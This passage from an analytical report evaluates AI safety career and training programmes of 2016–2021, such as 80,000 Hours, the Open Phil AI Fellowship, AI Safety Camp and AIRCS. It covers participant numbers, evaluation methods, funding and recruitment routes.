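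Random selection would give stronger evidence, and one career-advice organisation tried it in this period. Animal Advocacy Careers offered one-hour calls, much like those of 80,000 Hours, to people who wanted to help animals. It randomly chose 68 of 134 applicants for a call and told the rest that it could not help them. Six months after applying, the share of people who said they had found a new role in which they could do more for animals was about ten percentage points higher in the group offered calls than in the control group. In a second trial, the organisation randomly invited 161 of 321 applicants to take an online course.

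More people in the control groups failed to answer the final survey, so the groups who did answer may no longer have been comparable. When Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data, it found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also checked everyone's job on LinkedIn, which avoids the problem of missing replies, and found the results promising. But it checked only 7.5 to 13 months after people applied, too soon for many to have changed career.

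CFAR had also tried random selection in a small trial of its general workshops in 2012. Keys explained in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that CFAR did not repeat this when it surveyed later participants because it would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. The study measured things like happiness and productivity, so even a large control group would not have shown whether workshops lead to careers in AI safety.

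Kidd gave further reasons for not choosing MATS participants at random. Its mentors are volunteers who want to work with the best applicants, and he thought advanced AI might arrive within a few years, which made every group of participants too valuable to risk. Thomas-Walters answered that comparing past applicants would not require MATS to change whom it accepted. ML4Good has said it will try to follow up applicants rejected from its next programme.

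Small numbers would have been a serious obstacle to evaluating the four programmes of 2016–2021. An evaluator needs about 200 people in each group to distinguish reliably between entry rates of 13% and 5%. The first five AISC camps accepted 159 applicants and rejected 73, including some with no realistic chance. The Open Phil AI Fellowship rejected over 1,100 applicants but had only 30 fellows. 80,000 Hours was in a much better position, with over 2,000 applications for advice in 2021 alone.

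## Year-by-year activity: did the programmes keep people entering?

Supporters of the four programmes could argue that, whatever each new entrant cost, the programmes kept people coming into a small field while the public took little interest in it. This is true only if the programmes kept running, people entered AI safety through them every year, and fewer would have entered without them.

### What ran when

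| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours: individual advice | Group workshops | 278 people, June–December | Unknown | About 200 people | 284 calls | 831 calls |
| 80,000 Hours: large plan changes, all causes | 19 | 53 | 48 | Not comparable | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| Fellowship: new fellows | Not started | Not started | 7 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| AISC: participants | Not started | Not started | 47 | 48 | 24 | 22 |
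| AIRCS: workshops | Not started | Not started | 8 | 8 | 1 | None |
| AIRCS: places (estimate) | Not started | Not started | 120–160 | 120–160 | 15–20 | None |

The camp's figure for 2019 includes the 20 people in AISRP, and the AIRCS estimate assumes 15 to 20 people at each workshop. Large plan changes are those that 80,000 Hours rated 10 or higher.

Only 80,000 Hours was active throughout, and it was already well established. Its *End of year update on plan changes* (2016) gives a total of 1,854 since 2011, most of them small. The other three programmes began in 2018 and together offered roughly 175 to 215 places that year and about as many in 2019. They offered about 50 in 2020 and 27 in 2021, roughly 85% fewer than in 2019. Calls with 80,000 Hours increased about fourfold from 2019 to 2021, but a call of an hour or less is a poor substitute for a workshop, and many of the callers were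 interested in other causes.

The pandemic moved the camp online and stopped AIRCS, which had no reason to restart after MIRI's main project failed. Open Philanthropy's intake fell to five fellows in 2021, despite a record number of applicants, and recovered to eleven in 2022. None of these gaps seems to have had anything to do with a lack of public interest.

Policy partly explains why plan changes peaked in 2017. According to *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review*, the organisation decided during 2018 to aim for larger changes, in which people moved into more senior positions, and this would tend to produce fewer changes. But 80,000 Hours later lowered its estimate of plan changes per staff member by 20% for 2018 and 2019, and raised it for 2016 and 2017, so the decline was probably real.

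### Whether someone entered every year

The table shows when people took part, which can be years before they started work. A student who won a fellowship at the start of a PhD in 2018 would not have looked for a job until about 2023. But most of the AIRCS participants who had safety jobs or internships by the end of 2019 had found them within two years.

It is believable that the four programmes as a group brought people into AI safety work every year, but not that each programme did so separately. Suppose AISC brought in an average of two people a year who would not otherwise have entered, or eight from 2018 to 2021, which is within the range implied by Arb's estimate. By chance alone, it would bring in nobody in about one year out of seven, and there would be a 44% chance of at least one year with no entrants among the four. If the four programmes together brought in five people a year,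 a year with no entrants would be very unlikely.

Two or three people a year mattered in such a small field. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* collects several estimates for technical research, including one by Benjamin Todd of about 30 people in 2017 and 100 in 2022, an average gain of 14 a year. However, the estimates don't all use the same rule for who counts as a researcher. Vox put the number at about 50 worldwide in 2020, but CFAR had counted 66 at five organisations in December 2019.

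More detailed estimates of the field's growth are less helpful than they look. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) found slow growth until about 2020 and rapid growth afterwards, with the number of technical staff rising by 21% a year on average. But its model counts each organisation's present staff in every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. After a reader who remembered the field in 2015 put its size then at 30 people or fewer, the author accepted that the model's figure of about 50 for that year was too high.

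The earlier analysis instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding until 2022. Under that assumption, people join the field every year, whatever actually happened. Neither model can show how many people entered in, for example, 2019. There seems to be no public count of today's safety researchers by year of entry, although someone could probably make one from LinkedIn profiles, as Clay did for the alumni of nine fellowships.

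### The case for continuity

Open Philanthropy promised fellows up to five years of support, so up to 25 students could have been receiving it in 2020 and up to 30 in 2021, minus those who had finished. The small class of 2021 therefore did not mean a large drop in the number of students supported. Karnofsky (2019) reported in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that Open Philanthropy had recommended well over $100 million in grants across its main causes in 2018 and expected to do so again. The grants included continuing support for 80,000 Hours and CFAR. Its largest AI grant that year was a five-year one to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

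Training also takes years, so if the programmes had waited for public interest, new researchers would have arrived much later. A student who began a PhD after ChatGPT came out would finish in about 2027 or 2028. When attention returned in 2023, Dan Hendrycks was already running the Center for AI Safety, and Ethan Perez was doing safety research at Anthropic.

Demand for staff rose even before that. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates the start of Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, to 2021. Redwood Research also began to grow quickly that year. By then, people who had gone to a camp or workshop in 2018 or 2019 had had two or three years to prepare for jobs like these, unlike anyone who waited for ChatGPT.

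This is a good reason to train people before the public takes an interest, but it does not show that these particular programmes were necessary. Hendrycks and Perez, for example, would very likely have been doing much the same work in 2023 without a fellowship.

### Other routes into the field

The number of places on camps, workshops and fellowships collapsed after 2019, but the field seems to have grown faster a year or two later. This suggests that the programmes weren't essential and that many people entered by other routes. The evidence is weak, because earlier participants were still finishing their training and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 may have contributed to the growth.

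AI companies offered the strongest incentive to enter. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* puts the base salary of technical staff at private organisations at $200,000 to $300,000, compared with about $60,000 a year for a junior independent researcher. But the companies' hiring did not always bring new people into the field. In 2016 several important researchers moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, this raised spending on safety considerably, because the companies paid high salaries, but may have had less effect on the amount of research. Anthropic's founders also came from within the field, from OpenAI. Company hiring better explains the field's growth after the companies began to hire newcomers, some of whom had been through the four programmes.

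Research groups at universities were a more direct rival. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley held a yearly workshop that grew from 30 people in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, according to CHAI (2020). The 2020 workshop had about three times as many people as the fellowship, AISC and AIRCS together had places for that year. However, CHAI chose participants mainly on the recommendation of past participants, and most of those chosen already wanted to reduce the risks from advanced AI. The workshop's growth is therefore better evidence that the field was growing than that CHAI made it grow.

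CHAI's internships are stronger evidence. At least three of the eleven Open Phil fellows of 2022 had worked or interned there before Open Philanthropy chose them, so CHAI is more likely than the fellowship to have brought them into the field. MIRI took interns too. In August 2018, five people from CHAI and seven from MIRI met for a weekend workshop on alignment. CHAI (2018) lists Evan Hubinger, whom MIRI hired the following year, among the participants. People who ran one route into the field often came through another. Linda Linsefors, for example, had started AISC a few months before she attended the workshop as a MIRI intern.

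Student EA groups usually reached people earlier than the four programmes did. Respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey credited the groups very often, and Neel Nanda had joined one before his call with 80,000 Hours. This suggests that the groups interested people in AI safety and the programmes helped them act on that interest. The groups also depended partly on the same philanthropy as the programmes. In 2019 the EA Infrastructure Fund, which takes donations to support the movement, gave $220,000 to a scheme that pays people to run local groups. Giving the groups more credit would therefore mean giving the four programmes less, but not necessarily donors as a whole.

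Among other training programmes, MIRI held a summer programme every year from 2015 to 2019, and Prague hosted a summer school on AI alignment in 2018 and 2019, according to the *Predicted AI alignment event/meeting calendar*. MIRI's programme could not make up for the loss of AIRCS. MIRI ran both with CFAR staff (MIRI, 2019), and they used the same house in Bodega Bay, so the cancellation of CFAR's events in 2020 affected both. The Research Scholars Programme at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, in which people spent time doing research at the institute, was another good way to get experience, but it too relied on people meeting informally in person.

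A newer online course was much larger. In the summer of 2021, the EA group in Cambridge and its collaborators ran seminars on the safety of advanced AI for 168 participants, with 28 discussion leaders. That was more participants than the first five AI Safety Camps had in total, and about six times the number of places at the camp and the fellowship in 2021. Seminars demand less than a research project, but if anything kept many newcomers moving towards the field that year, it was probably this course and 80,000 Hours.

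Machine learning was also growing quickly, and the larger pool of potential applicants could by itself explain the rise in applications for Open Philanthropy's fellowship. One reader of the 2025 growth analysis quoted an estimate that annual machine learning publications had been doubling about every two years. At that rate, publications would have grown 2.8-fold between 2018 and 2021. Fellowship applications grew 2.2-fold, with nearly all of the increase in 2020.

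AI Safety Camp had 69 applicants in 2019, 39 in 2021 and 229 for the camp that began in January 2022. The growth of machine learning was too gradual to explain this jump, and ChatGPT had not yet been released. Mentors chose the topics for the first time at the 2022 camp, which may have made it more attractive, and some of the applicants may have come from the Cambridge seminars. ChatGPT then made surprisingly little difference, with 219 people applying to join teams at the 2023 camp and 240 at the 2024 camp.

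### Dependence on a few donors

Open Philanthropy paid for the whole fellowship until the Future of Life Institute shared the cost of the last class. It was also an important funder of the two organisations behind AIRCS. MIRI expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019, up from $3.5 million in 2018 and $2.1 million in 2017 (MIRI 2018). Open Philanthropy's February 2019 grant to MIRI was worth about $1.3 million a year, or 28% of the planned spending, on top of three-year support that began in October 2017.

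MIRI did have many smaller supporters. Its *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reports that the 2019 fundraiser brought in $601,120, including matching funds, from more than 250 donors, enough for about a month and a half at the planned rate of spending. CFAR was in a weaker position. Its *Progress Report & Future Plans* (2019) put reserves at about 12 months of spending and described long-term institutional funding as uncertain, which made it hard to plan ahead. Burnout was also a substantial reason for five of the 13 departures among long-term employees.

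Open Philanthropy provided half of the money in 80,000 Hours' early 2017 funding round. 80,000 Hours prepared its review of 2019 in November of that year but waited until April 2020 to publish it, because it wanted to hear from some of its largest donors before asking others for support (80,000 Hours, 2020). The delay suggests that it still relied on a few large donors.

AI Safety Camp (AISC) was the exception, since Open Philanthropy never funded it. Remmelt Ellen, one of its organisers, discussed the reasons in comments on a funding appeal by the camp. Open Philanthropy's grant programmes favoured university courses and people whom organisers had selected as highly talented, and the camp offered neither. The camp's organisers also did not want to choose research topics to please a funder. Ellen thought his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had probably not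 helped. The only application he mentioned, a short one in early 2023 to replace FTX money that the camp had frozen, failed.

The camp relied on the LTFF instead, but the LTFF also supported the other programmes' organisers. Between July 2018 and the end of 2020, it gave about $679,000 to MIRI, $324,000 to CFAR, $191,000 to 80,000 Hours and $95,000 to the camps. The EA Infrastructure Fund gave 80,000 Hours another $941,000 in the same period. EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as another funder of the camp. This diversified the camp's funding less than it seems, because the same person had evaluated the camp for both funds in the round before the 2024 appeal. He was too busy to look at it in detail, and from what he had seen, most of its projects did not interest him much.

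The programmes could therefore survive years of public indifference more easily than losing the support of a few grantmakers. AISC nearly closed in 2024, even though the public was far more interested in AI than it had been in 2018.

### How narrow the recruitment was

The programmes recruited from a fairly small pool. Respondents to the 2020 survey named 66 EA groups, but Rose found that groups at four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) received between 40% and 55% of the credit given to EA groups. This is partly because some groups at other leading universities did not start until 2016 or later. Some respondents had also founded or organised the group they credited, so they were not typical members.

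*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites a figure of 450 highly engaged EA members working on AI safety in 2021. This is more than its own estimate of 400 researchers in the field a year later, so the 450 must include people with other jobs or a much looser connection to the work. Even so, EA members probably made up a large part of the field.

The fellowship was narrow in a different way, with its winners concentrated at a few universities. Of the 23 fellows in the classes of 2019 to 2021, eight were at Stanford, seven at Berkeley and three at MIT, according to the biographies Open Philanthropy published. One Berkeley professor, Moritz Hardt, supervised or co-supervised four of them. Open Philanthropy did try to reach people outside EA. In October 2021, Asya Bergal sent the call for applications to the mailing list of Women in Machine Learning, a professional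 network. The fellows had more in common with other top machine learning researchers than with EA members, which may be why so few of the early ones went on to work mainly on safety.

AISC and CFAR both reached beyond California. CFAR held 23% of its workshop days in Europe in 2018 and 2019, mostly in the Czech Republic. But the same people kept appearing in Europe too. Jan Kulveit, for example, helped organise the second AISC near Prague, received an LTFF grant for a summer school on AI, took over a European summer programme from CFAR and was a senior member of the Research Scholars Programme in Oxford.

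Close ties between the programmes made it easy to pass a promising person from one to the next, but they also meant that a new programme might mostly attract people the others had already reached. AIRCS did the most to find programmers outside EA, so its end probably narrowed recruitment more than one would expect from the number of places lost.

### Whether there were enough people when demand rose

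The number of people who wanted to enter the field grew faster than the number of training places. Between 2020 and 2022, applications for advice from 80,000 Hours rose about sixfold, while the vacancies on its job board rose from 1,820 to 4,317 a year. Both figures cover all cause areas, and the number of vacancies depends partly on how widely the staff searched. AISC, which had once accepted nearly everyone, turned most applicants away in 2022.

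80,000 Hours restarted its headhunting service in 2023 partly because there were more jobs to fill, particularly in AI safety, policy and security. This suggests that employers still wanted help finding suitable experienced people, though 80,000 Hours also had a larger network to search and expected advanced AI sooner than before. In 2024, Arb could not tell whether the field was held back mainly by a shortage of researchers or of money to pay them.

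Funders valued senior staff highly well before demand rose. 80,000 Hours asked donors and researchers how much it was worth to get someone one to three years sooner into one of the more senior positions it was aiming for, and their answers were typically equivalent to over $1 million in extra donations. By 2023, the programmes of 2018 and 2019 had had time to produce a few people with enough experience for such positions, but most of the 22 people who attended AISC in 2021 had not had time to gain it.
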